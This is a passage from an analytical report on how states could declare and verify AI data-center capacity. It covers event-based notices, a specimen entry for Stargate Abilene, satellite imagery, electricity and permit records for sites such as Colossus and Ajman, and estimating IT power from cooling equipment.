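Annual updates would be too slow for a site that grows like Abilene. The EU scheme collects reports by May 15 for the previous calendar year, and operators must average the installed power if it changed during that year. Abilene had 103 MW of IT power from late September 2025 and 206 MW from December 24. Under the EU method, a report filed on May 15, 2026 would have given about 111 MW, the average for the part of 2025 when the site was running. The site had 206 MW on the filing date, and Epoch AI estimates that it doubled to 412 MW about a week later.

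States could instead tie updates to events, much as New START did for new weapons. The dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* suggest a workable sequence of events. Land clearing for the first two buildings began around May 31, 2024. By June 28, 2025, the cooling equipment for Building 1 was in place and Oracle had started delivering racks. The building was fully operational around September 26, nearly 16 months after the clearing began.

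A state could send a first notice when the land is cleared, giving the site's boundary and planned IT power. It could send further notices when a building gets its roof, when its cooling equipment is in place, when a substation begins supplying power, and when the building first operates. The other state could watch for the events that happen outdoors and ask about any that occurred without a notice.

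It is harder to tell from outside when a data center first starts operating. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four operating buildings at Abilene. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which implied that only two buildings were running, and Epoch AI corrected its estimate. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in a satellite image from March 24, but Epoch AI now estimates that they started operating around May 23.

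Companies also mean different things by "delivery". Vantage's delivery date for its first Shackelford building is the day it hands the building to the tenant, before full operation. When Oracle said in September that it had "delivered" six Abilene buildings to its customer, Epoch AI took this to mean that the chips were installed and ready. States could define first operation as the day the first AI chips in a building become available to a user, and require another notice when the whole building is ready.

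Some changes require no construction. New chips can raise computing capacity within the same power limit, and a sale can change the chip owner overnight. The parties could require notice when IT power or H100e changes by more than, say, 10 percent, or when the operator, chip owner or class of user changes. They would also need notice of cancelled and paused plans. Otherwise, a rival might keep counting the capacity that OpenAI decided not to build at Abilene.

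### A specimen entry for Abilene

The entry below describes the Stargate campus as of September 10, 2026, with its boundary set by who owns the chips. It uses public facts and estimates, and the US government has not declared or endorsed any of it. Some of the power details come from Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name | OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Epoch AI |
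| Location | 5502 Spinks Road, Abilene, Texas 79601; the government would add coordinates and a diagram | Public records |
| Boundary | Eight Stargate buildings, their substations and gas plant; Microsoft's neighboring campus excluded | Chip-owner rule |
| Buildings | Six delivered, two unfinished | Oracle statement |
| Power connection | Texas grid (ERCOT); substations of 200 MW and 1,000 MW | Cleanview; Epoch AI |
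| On-site generation | Gas turbines, 360 MW, for backup | Permits; Oracle description |
| Cooling type | Air-cooled chillers, closed liquid loop | Satellite images; company information |
| IT power | 618 MW delivered; 824 MW planned | Oracle statement; Crusoe figure of 103 MW per building |
| Computing capacity | About 764,000 H100e; 1,019,000 planned | Epoch AI estimate |
| Construction stage | Buildings 7 and 8 roofed, interiors in progress | Satellite images from July |
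| Next expected event | Buildings 7 and 8 begin operating, about November 1, 2026 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Operator | Crusoe | Company statement |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Epoch AI, marked confident |
| Class of user | Commercial AI developer (OpenAI) | Epoch AI, marked confident |

A government would need to clarify or fill in several of these lines. Oracle describes the gas plant as a backup, and the campus draws mainly on the grid, but O'Brien also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying during a 2025 visit that "we're burning gas to run this data center." The turbines would look the same either way, so the declaration should state how the operator normally uses them. The entry omits facility power because public estimates disagree, but the operator could supply a single figure.

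Computing capacity is the least certain line in the entry. Epoch AI noticed that the chillers for Buildings 3 and 4 were slightly larger than those for the first two, although the buildings had the same design. It inferred that the servers drew more power and probably used Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and estimated the number of chips at 100,800. Oracle presumably knows the actual number, and the US government would have to ask for it before signing the entry.

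## What can satellites see of a data center?

Satellite images supplied several lines of the specimen entry for Abilene, including the cooling type and the stage of construction. Analysts mostly use electro-optical images, which record reflected sunlight and look like aerial photographs. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell them for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and lower-resolution ones are free. Governments with reconnaissance satellites can probably see more, but they publish little, so most of the public evidence comes from commercial and free images.

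Epoch AI explains how it reads these images in its notes on methods. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) is a longer guide that covers two sites as examples, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis. Its author had earlier helped label Epoch AI's images, so the two sources are not fully independent.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

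A data center's main building is large, usually with a flat, pale roof, and from above it could easily be a warehouse. Epoch AI therefore looks around it for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Cold stores also have cooling units, hospitals have generators and smelters have substations, but few other buildings have all three. A big building with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse.

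Cooling towers are blocks with a few large circular fans on top, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with a grid of small fans. The Colossus site in Memphis has both. Backup generators are also boxes in neat rows, but their lack of fans on top helps analysts tell them from chillers. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are larger, and their exhaust stacks look like circles from above. Aerial photographs of the stacks at Memphis showed more turbines than the company's permits allowed.

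Ordinary data centers also have cooling units, generators and substations. An AI site should have more cooling for its floor area because its racks are denser, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to hide its AI chips could disguise the extra cooling fairly easily. A few designs, including Amazon's standard one, have no obvious outdoor cooling.

Substations look different from country to country. In the United States, a substation is usually an open gray lot with transformers, steel frames and metal bars that carry the current, and power lines often lead to it. In China, builders often put a rectangular building over the equipment, although cables still come out of the building. In the Gulf, operators may keep substations indoors to protect them from the heat. If the cables also run underground, an indoor substation can look like any other outbuilding, and an analyst familiar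 with American sites might conclude that the data center has no large power supply.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could make satellite checks more effective by promising not to interfere with them, as they did in START. Such a promise would have to allow roofs built over substations for ordinary reasons. Labeling a covered substation on the site diagram would remove most of the difficulty.

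An analyst also has to decide which equipment belongs to the site. At Ajman, the local utility has a power station in a white-roofed building just northwest of the data center. Without a map or ownership records, an observer could mistake it for part of the campus. Substations near American data centers can serve unrelated customers too.

### Resolution

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. In a 10-meter image, each pixel covers a square 10 meters on a side, and anything much smaller blends into its surroundings. The table shows how many pixels various features would occupy. The sizes of the generator and the chiller fan are typical values, and the other two come from the sites named.

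| Feature | Size | At 10 m | At 50 cm | At 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned footprint at Ajman | 100,000 m² | 1,000 pixels | 400,000 pixels | 1.1 million pixels |
| Backup generator in its housing | 12 m long | About 1 pixel long | 24 pixels long | 40 pixels long |
| Cooling tower fan at Google's Omaha site | 5.5 m across | Less than 1 pixel | 11 pixels across | 18 pixels across |
| Small fan on a chiller | 0.9 m across | Less than 1 pixel | About 2 pixels across | 3 pixels across |

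The European satellite program Sentinel-2 photographs most land every few days and provides free images at 10-meter resolution, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. At 50 centimeters, an analyst can identify the main equipment and usually tell a cooling tower from a row of generators. Counting the small fans on a chiller requires a resolution of 30 centimeters or better. At Abilene, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each chiller, a figure it needed to estimate the site's power.

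The Ajman site shows the difference between coarse and fine images. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14, 2024 shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it, which indicated disturbed ground. A sharper image taken a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

Analysts often use low-resolution images to find a site and high-resolution images to identify it. Epoch AI read in a news report that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, so it only had to search images of that county, where it found a large area of freshly cleared land. It then zoomed in and compared the buildings with those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

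### From cleared land to a finished building

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages:

1. Clearing the site
2. Laying out the data halls
3. Building the foundations
4. Putting up the steel frame
5. Roofing
6. Cladding the walls
7. Installing the cooling equipment and substations
8. Commissioning, when engineers test the equipment and bring it into use

Clearing is the easiest stage to detect because it changes the color of a large area. Once the foundations are laid, and before the roof goes on, an image may show how the builder has divided the floor, which an analyst could use to estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold. The finished roof hides this layout, so an observer needs an image taken during those few weeks, though it may be possible to buy one later from a company's archive.

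Workers install the cooling units, generators and substation mostly outdoors, so an analyst can count the equipment as it goes in. Most of the last stage happens indoors, out of view. An image can also show that a substation is complete, but not whether the utility has switched it on.

Data centers are built slowly enough for outsiders to follow. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A rival that checked free satellite images once a month would have many months to ask about a new site before it started running. The rival could also see whether work had paused, as happened in January 2025 on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

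Images are less useful for predicting how large a site will become. If the owner has not cleared the land for a later phase, images cannot show it, and the number of planned buildings has to come from documents or the declaration. Work can also continue after a site opens. At Colossus, containers and open storage, probably for construction, were still visible beside the running data center in October 2025.

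### The steel at Ajman

Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced the Ajman project on October 15, 2024. It planned 20 halls of 5 MW each and said it had broken ground. The Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. An image from May 2024, before any announcement, shows two construction yards on the land.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists had an image from April 3 showing unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern side. That image alone doesn't rule out that the steel went up in the next 18 days, but later images make this unlikely. On May 28 and June 10, pale material, probably concrete slabs, was still being laid over the dark foundation layer. The metal frame was nearing completion only around August 22, when the foundation was still exposed at the eastern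 end.

Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", for example steel that had been made but not yet put up. A declaration could avoid this ambiguity by defining each stage by something visible, such as a frame standing over the whole foundation.

The images were also a better guide to the schedule than the first announcement. In October 2024, Khazna expected the site to operate by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025, it expected the first phase to be ready in December 2026, more than a year later. A Sentinel-2 image from November 13, 2025 shows the roof well advanced, which is consistent with the later date. A foreign planner relying on the original announcement would have counted 100 MW of new capacity much too early.

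Ajman was a favorable case because its location was public and several good images were available. Even so, the case shows only that imagery can reveal an error about something large and outdoors. If Khazna had misstated the number of chips it had ordered, no image would have shown the error.

### Signs that a site is running

Moving fans are among the best signs in an ordinary satellite image that a data center is operating. Many satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart. A turning fan blade moves between the exposures, so the combined picture has patches of false color over a running fan and usually none over a still one.

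Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats colored patches on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. It estimates that the site has 133 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports colored patches on only a few of the first building's fans and construction equipment still on the site. It concludes that construction was in its final phase and counts no operating capacity.

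These judgments are reasonable, but a turning fan shows only that the cooling equipment is on. Engineers run fans during tests, and a working site may need fewer of them on a cold day. Parked cars show that people are there, but those people may be construction workers. After two buildings at Abilene looked complete in an image, Epoch AI counted them as operating before they were.

A cooling tower releases warm, moist air, which may form a visible plume when the weather is cool or humid. A plume is good evidence that the tower is working. The lack of one is only weak evidence that the data center is idle, because a working tower may produce no visible plume on a hot, dry day, and air-cooled chillers never produce one.

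### Thermal images

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so it can work at night and might show heat from chillers, roofs and substations that an ordinary image misses. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running. A state checking a rival's data centers could rarely fly drones over them, so it would need a thermal satellite.

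Until recently, the main difficulty with thermal imaging was low resolution. The free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 meters, so a site of 100,000 square meters would fill only about ten pixels. SatVu, a London company, offers 3.5-meter thermal images. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a post aimed at investors, SatVu says that it can detect when a site starts operating, often days or weeks before the public announcement, and identify which units in an electrical yard are under load.

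These are a vendor's claims, and there appears to be no published independent test of them on data centers. The post gives no error rate. Its one close-up shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which, like a data center, runs many computers at high power. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, SatVu's first satellite took that picture before its camera failed, and the company had no satellite in orbit when it released the image. It launched the replacement, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026.

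One picture of a working site can't show how often the method would mistake an idle site for a running one. A useful test would compare thermal images of many data centers, including some idle ones, with the operators' records of power use on the same days. SatVu also advertises monitoring that works regardless of weather, although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. It promises up to 20 visits a day, according to DataCentreNews UK, but this depends on a group of satellites it has yet to build.

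Academic work on what satellites can see of a data center is at an early stage. *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, 2025), a poster from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists tracking the heat of several data centers over time as future work.

Fortune (2026) describes a preprint in which a team led from the University of Cambridge used NASA data to study land surface temperatures around more than 6,000 data centers. The team found average warming of about 2°C, and up to 9°C in some places, with effects as far as 10 kilometers away. If computing caused this warming, a rival could detect a running site with free data.

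That interpretation is doubtful. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, notes that the analysis only implies that the warming comes from waste heat from cooling. In Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C*, Chris Preist of the University of Bristol suggests that some of the warming may come from the building itself, for example when sunlight heats it.

A rough calculation supports this caution. If a site releases 300 MW of heat that spreads evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometers, an area of about 314 square kilometers, the heat amounts to about 1 watt per square meter. Sunlight delivers nearly 200 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. Waste heat could warm the area next to the chillers, but it is unlikely to explain much warming 10 kilometers away. Replacing a field with a roof and a parking lot can also warm the surface,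 whether or not the chips are running.

Thermal images of surfaces close to the equipment would be less affected by sunlight if they were taken at night. Even so, surface temperature is a poor measure of how much power a site uses, because fans blow most of the heat away in the air, and a cooling tower removes much of it by evaporating water, with only a modest rise in temperature. Thermal images may eventually become good evidence that a building is running, but they would still give only a rough idea of its load.

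### Radar images

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, which blocks ordinary and thermal cameras. This would be most useful in places that are cloudy for months at a time. Metal frames and equipment reflect radar strongly, and analysts can compare two radar images to find ground that machines have disturbed. Radar should therefore be able to track land clearing, framing and the arrival of large equipment.

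Nobody seems to have published a test of radar on AI data centers, and the Federation of American Scientists lists it only as a subject for further research. Even if radar works well, it will not show the racks under a metal roof, because the metal reflects microwaves.

### What Heim and Pilz doubted

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had earlier estimated the number of data centers in the world, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to tell from an image what type of chips a data center has, how many it has, or how much power it uses.

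According to the Federation's study, satellites can't observe chips or other indoor equipment, but their images are still valuable for checking visible infrastructure, following construction and making broad estimates of capacity. An image could show a state whether a declared site exists or whether a building there has a roof. The state could not confirm the number or type of chips from the image alone. The IAEA uses satellite images for similarly limited purposes, to assess what states tell it and to plan inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note.

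Power consumption is the hardest of the three to observe because it can change from one hour to the next, and a finished data center may look the same whether its chips are busy or idle. Construction leaves large marks that last for months, so even occasional images can record it. Recent high-resolution images are harder to obtain than old ones, and each can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 an image, weekly pictures of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $5 million a year. That is a lot for a research group, though little for a major government, and the pictures would still show each site at only one moment a week. For Google's Omaha site, where land clearing began in November 2021, Epoch AI lists five high-resolution images.

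Capacity changes more slowly than consumption, so satellite images are more useful for estimating capacity. At Memphis, the local utility had marked a planned substation on a satellite image and given its capacity as 150 MW. The Federation's analyst saw a third substation of about the same size in an image from October 2025 and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility had announced another 150 MW for the site in May 2025, so the estimate was broadly right, though this was not a blind test. The estimate also depended on the utility's published figure for the earlier substation, because the image alone showed only the size of a concrete lot and the equipment on it.

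## What do electricity records and permits reveal?

A company that wants to build a large data center in the United States usually has to apply to several public bodies, and anyone can read many of the resulting documents. These can contain facts that no satellite image shows, such as how much electricity a utility has agreed to supply. Some also appear before any construction is visible.

| Record | When it usually appears | What it shows | Main weakness |
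|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Before or early in construction | How much power the developer wants, and where | The developer may never build the project |
| Utility statement or board vote | When the utility approves or starts the supply | How much power the grid will provide | It leaves out on-site generation |
| Air permit application | Before generators arrive, if the company follows the rules | Number, model and capacity of generators | Backup generators may not cover the whole site |
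| Building permit | Before each phase of construction | Address, owner and often floor plans | It rarely mentions chips |
| Tax agreement | Before or during construction | The company, the site and the promised investment | The promises may change |

Grid records begin with a request for power. Memphis's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), treats any request of 5 MW or more as a large load. MLGW and its federal power supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), must first study the effect on the grid, at the customer's expense (MLGW, 2025). TVA's board must also approve any project that needs more than 100 MW, according to the Memphis Flyer.

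Air permits can give more detail about the site. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs a permit for them. Epoch AI finds that the applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Companies often install enough backup generators to power the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity is then a fair estimate of facility power. But the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity, so this method would underestimate their power use.

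Public documents can describe a site years before it opens. In July 2026, NextEra Energy Resources' *Paducah American Energy Hub* (2026) gave the county, acreage and planned capacity of a Kentucky data center that would open in 2028 at the earliest. The planned capacity was "up to 1,800 MW", so the company could build less.

Projects also fall behind schedule. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, used images, permits and other public sources to forecast that the Stargate campus in Abilene would reach 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. By September 10, the six delivered buildings had only about 865 MW, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4.

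### Requested, contracted, installed and used power

News reports often give a number of megawatts without explaining which of four quantities it measures:

- Requested power is what a company has asked a utility to supply.
- Contracted power is the most that the utility has agreed to supply.
- Installed power is what the substations or generators at the site could deliver.
- Used power is what the site draws at a given moment.

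These quantities differed for months at Colossus, the Memphis data center that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built in 2024. xAI asked for 150 MW from the grid and later for another 150 MW. In January 2025, the head of the utility told Fortune (2025) that it was uncertain "when or if" the second load would come online. By May, the utility expected to supply it no later than December.

Satellite images showed that the substation for the second 150 MW was in place by October 2025. But TVA's board did not authorize the additional firm power until February 2026, according to WHVO Radio's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. In October, xAI had requested 300 MW and had substations for about 300 MW, but the board had approved only 150 MW. TVA's public recap of the February meeting did not mention the vote (TVA, 2026), so even a careful reader could have missed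 it.

Used power is the hardest of the four to find, since utilities rarely publish one customer's consumption. It can also differ from the contracted amount by design. xAI agreed to reduce its use of grid power when demand was high, and the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) describes 150 MW of batteries on the site. The batteries could keep the chips running for a while after the grid supply fell.

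### Colossus and its 35 turbines

xAI put Colossus in a former Electrolux factory, so there was no new main building for a satellite to detect. The Chamber of Commerce announced the project on June 5, 2024, after local officials had negotiated with the company privately for months, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center is a nonprofit legal group that represents opponents of the project. It dates the arrival of the first gas turbines to shortly after the announcement.

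The factory's existing substation could supply only 8 MW. To get more, xAI needed a new substation, an upgraded transmission line and the approval of TVA's board, according to MLGW's *xAI FAQ* (2024). Saad (2024) reported in *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* that the board approved 150 MW on November 7. The new substation began supplying the site on May 1, 2025, after which the utility delivered 142 MW through it and 8 MW through the old one. Until then, the turbines had powered the first phase of the data center, so a rival who looked only at the grid supply would have greatly underestimated the site's power use.

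Sources disagree about the turbine permits. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. According to the law center's timeline, the county health department found no permits when the center asked in August 2024, xAI applied for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county approved them on July 2. *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (De Chant, 2025) confirms the July approval, so the law center's dates are probably right. If so, xAI had only applied for the 15 turbines when the center photographed the site in spring 2025.

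On April 9, 2025, the law center obtained photographs from a chartered aircraft that showed 35 turbines. De Chant reports that together they could generate up to 421 MW, an average of about 12 MW each. An analyst who relied on the application would have missed 20 of them, or about 240 MW of capacity if they were of average size.

The photographs did not show how many of the turbines were running. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were, but thermal images from a second flight on April 24 showed more than 30 running. The law center had an interest in the result, but it published pictures that others could examine. xAI later removed the extra turbines, and the Federation's analyst counted 12 in a satellite image from October 19.

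The Federation also reports that estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and considers them in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. That capacity was the sum of two grid supplies, one in service and one awaiting approval when the utility gave the figure, not a measurement of the site's consumption. The turbines' 421 MW also falls within the estimated range, so the cooling equipment could be used to rule out a site of 50 MW or 1,000 MW, but not to settle whether the utility's figure or the turbines' capacity was the better guide to the data center's size.

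### When a data center makes its own electricity

Grid records show even less about Colossus 2, xAI's next site in Memphis. In May 2025, the utility said that xAI had discussed anything from 260 MW to 1.1 GW but had not submitted a final request. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that the data center started operating in January 2026 but joined TVA's grid only around the end of November. Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm the figure. Skidmore also notes that it is unclear how much of the company's computing equipment in the area is running and how much is installed but has no power.

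On-site generation leaves other records, though they may be in another state or under an affiliate's name. The turbines for Colossus 2 stand across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former power plant that an xAI affiliate, MZX Tech, bought in July 2025. A search of Tennessee's permits for xAI's name would not have found the turbines.

The best early clue to xAI's plans was a preliminary document that its consultants sent to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The law center obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, and E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* reported that the plans implied 40 to 90 turbines. xAI did not apply to Mississippi for a permit for 41 turbines until January 2026. By then, according to a lawsuit by the civil rights group NAACP, the company had been installing turbines for months. The lawsuit alleges that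 at least 27 were on the site by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW.

The permit was late partly because of a dispute over definitions. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on flatbed trailers. A federal judge rejected that argument on October 30, 2026, and allowed the case to proceed (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). She has not ruled on the complaint's factual claims. A declaration should therefore list all generating equipment that serves a site, including trailer-mounted units and plants outside its boundary, whether or not local law requires a permit.

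A count of turbines can also become outdated quickly. In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. Skidmore cites July reports of an agreement by the company to take away 69 turbines within a year, before a permanent plant replaced them. States could instead ask for the total generating capacity and require a new notice when it changes substantially.

Gas turbines also need a large fuel supply. At 35 percent efficiency, 421 MW of turbines running at full power would burn about 2.7 million cubic meters of natural gas a day. At the first Colossus site, xAI paid for an 8-inch connection to a 16-inch gas main. Observers may be able to see a new pipeline being built, but the pipe's size gives only an upper limit on consumption, and other customers may share the main.

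Exhaust is weaker evidence. The law center cites a study using NASA data that found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, after xAI arrived. The industrial park around Colossus also contains a TVA gas plant and a steel works, so it would be hard to attribute such a small increase to one site, let alone use it to calculate that site's power.

SpaceX's new site at Starbase, Texas, may never appear in grid records. According to *83 дня вместо нескольких лет* (2026), a Russian news article, state filings describe 35 gas turbines with a total capacity of about 750 MW and no connection to the public grid. Freedom Bunker's *Bloom Energy Booms On SpaceX’s $24 Billion Data Center Plans* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that another filing proposes about 4.3 GW of fuel cells. Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it, so an analyst could not find them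 by looking for turbine exhaust stacks. They still need gas and, in this case, a filing with the Texas environmental regulator. But the 4.3 GW is a plan, and the manufacturer has a backlog of about $20 billion in orders, so the filing is weak evidence of when the site will have the power.

### What the public can read in three places

American records are extensive, but local governments differ in what they publish, and even a public meeting may reveal little. WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026) reports that when TVA changed its electricity rates for data centers in August 2026, an official showed the board a single slide and TVA did not publish the underlying calculations.

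The federal government has also had trouble collecting energy data from cryptocurrency miners, a closely related industry. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration, its energy statistics agency, began a mandatory survey of miners. The industry sued, and within weeks the agency abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The agency's regular survey of generators is public and covers power plants of 1 MW or more, but it has traditionally included only those with a grid connection, so it could miss a site like Starbase.

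The European Union's reporting scheme collects each data center's actual energy consumption, which American public records rarely contain, but the public sees only combined totals. The scheme exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, which are among the sites a rival would most want to know about.

European air permits are more accessible to the public. EU law requires a permit for any site whose generators and other fuel-burning equipment have a combined heat input of 50 MW or more, and authorities must publish the permit. At 40 percent efficiency, 50 MW of heat input produces about 20 MW of electricity, so a large data center's backup generators can exceed the threshold even if they rarely run.

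In China, local governments publish some notices about data center projects, but outsiders have fewer ways to get other information about them than in the United States. Unlike TVA, the state-owned grid companies do not vote on individual customers' power supplies in public meetings. China has rules on access to government information, but a Chinese legal group would be very unlikely to photograph a data center's turbines from the air, publish the pictures and sue the owner.

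### The advantage of reading a rival's records

This difference already gives Chinese analysts an advantage. They can read American board votes, permits and court filings from China, while American analysts studying Chinese sites depend more on satellite images and whatever notices they can find. Intelligence services may narrow the gap, but doing so takes money and involves risk.

If the two countries exchanged lists with the same categories of information, China would therefore learn less from the American list than the United States would from China's, and would have less reason to trade. China could also check the American list more easily. It could compare the entry for Abilene with substation ratings and turbine permits, and a false figure from Washington could contradict documents that American companies had already filed.

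States could reduce the imbalance by attaching the same documents to every entry, such as the grid supply agreement and a list of generators. But a document a government selects for a rival is weaker evidence than one a company filed for its own purposes. xAI's turbine application was incomplete, and the public learned this because a group independent of both the company and the government could request the county's files and hire an airplane.

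## How well can a declared capacity be checked from outside?

A rival without access to a company's filings has to estimate a site's capacity from the equipment it can see, and the cooling equipment is usually the best guide. The rival estimates how much heat the equipment can remove, then converts that figure into IT power and then into computing capacity. Epoch AI has published its method in enough detail to show how these conversions work and where they go wrong.

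### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between their visible features and the heat they can remove. The useful features are the type of cooling, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space each unit takes up. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. Once an analyst has a capacity for each unit, the rest is arithmetic:

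cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat that the cooling equipment removes but that doesn't come from the computers. It should lie between 1 and the peak PUE, which is only 1.2 for a Google site under Epoch AI's assumptions.

Facility power is less certain than IT power because it depends on cooling efficiency. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two. This is another reason for states to declare IT power.

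### A Google building in Omaha

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these features, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document makes it possible to check this figure. It gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, a unit of heat removal equal to 4,396 watts:

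144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent. Epoch AI used a detailed aerial photograph from the company Vexcel, but fans this large are also easy to measure in a good satellite image.

Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1 to 1.2 gives 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW per building, which implies an overhead of about 2.7. The methodology includes no figure for the overhead and no explanation of the difference.

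The two figures may differ because Google installed spare towers, sized them for the hottest and most humid days, or left room for denser equipment. Epoch AI may also have relied more on other evidence, such as the regulatory filings it lists among its sources for the site. The commercial tracker Cleanview's *Omaha* gives the first building 87 MW, which is much closer to 79 than to 175, but it doesn't state whether this is IT power or how Cleanview arrived at the figure.

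The close match with the permit therefore confirms only the cooling capacity. Suppose the United States declared 79 MW for this building. A foreign analyst who applied the published formulas literally would calculate at least 175 MW and might accuse the United States of hiding more than half of the building's capacity. The building's entry in the declaration could prevent this by giving the total cooling capacity and the share of it that is spare.

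### From megawatts to chips

If a company has disclosed its chips, an analyst can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 is the overhead for equipment outside the servers. Colossus 2 is a good example because SpaceX described the site in a stock-market filing. The first cluster had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the power of the servers, so the cluster's IT power was 210 × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW. Each processor can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, which gives the computing capacity:

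110,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second

5.5 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 278,000 H100e

Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose enough to make it possible. Usually the analyst has to go in the other direction:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads for a recent Nvidia system, 1.53 and 1.14, multiply to 1.74. Epoch AI also applies this combined figure to other companies' chips. At that ratio, about 45 MW of the 79 MW in an Omaha building would reach the AI chips.

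The number of chips then depends on their type. When Epoch AI infers the type from the opening date, it allows about three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Epoch AI labels every chip type and quantity in its database as either a company disclosure or an estimate.

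### How large are the errors?

The widest error range comes from manufacturers' specifications, which suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the unit. An earlier version of Epoch AI's explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, specifically mentioned fan speed. With this error range, the Omaha towers could remove anywhere from 105 to 421 MW of heat.

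Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites and found its estimates near-perfect. For other sites, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value about 80 percent of the time. The estimate for a site with 100 MW of IT power would then fall between 71 and 140 MW about four times in five.

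The range of 77 to 118 percent probably overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before tuning. Good agreement with those sites is therefore weak evidence that the model would be accurate for a new one. Some of the reference values are also estimates. A stronger test would be to freeze the model, publish estimates for sites it has never covered, and compare them with figures that the operators release later.

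The database also consists mostly of American sites. A rival might do worse in a country where operators buy different cooling equipment and publish less about it, or where the government wants to mislead foreign analysts.

### Mistaking one kind of cooling for another

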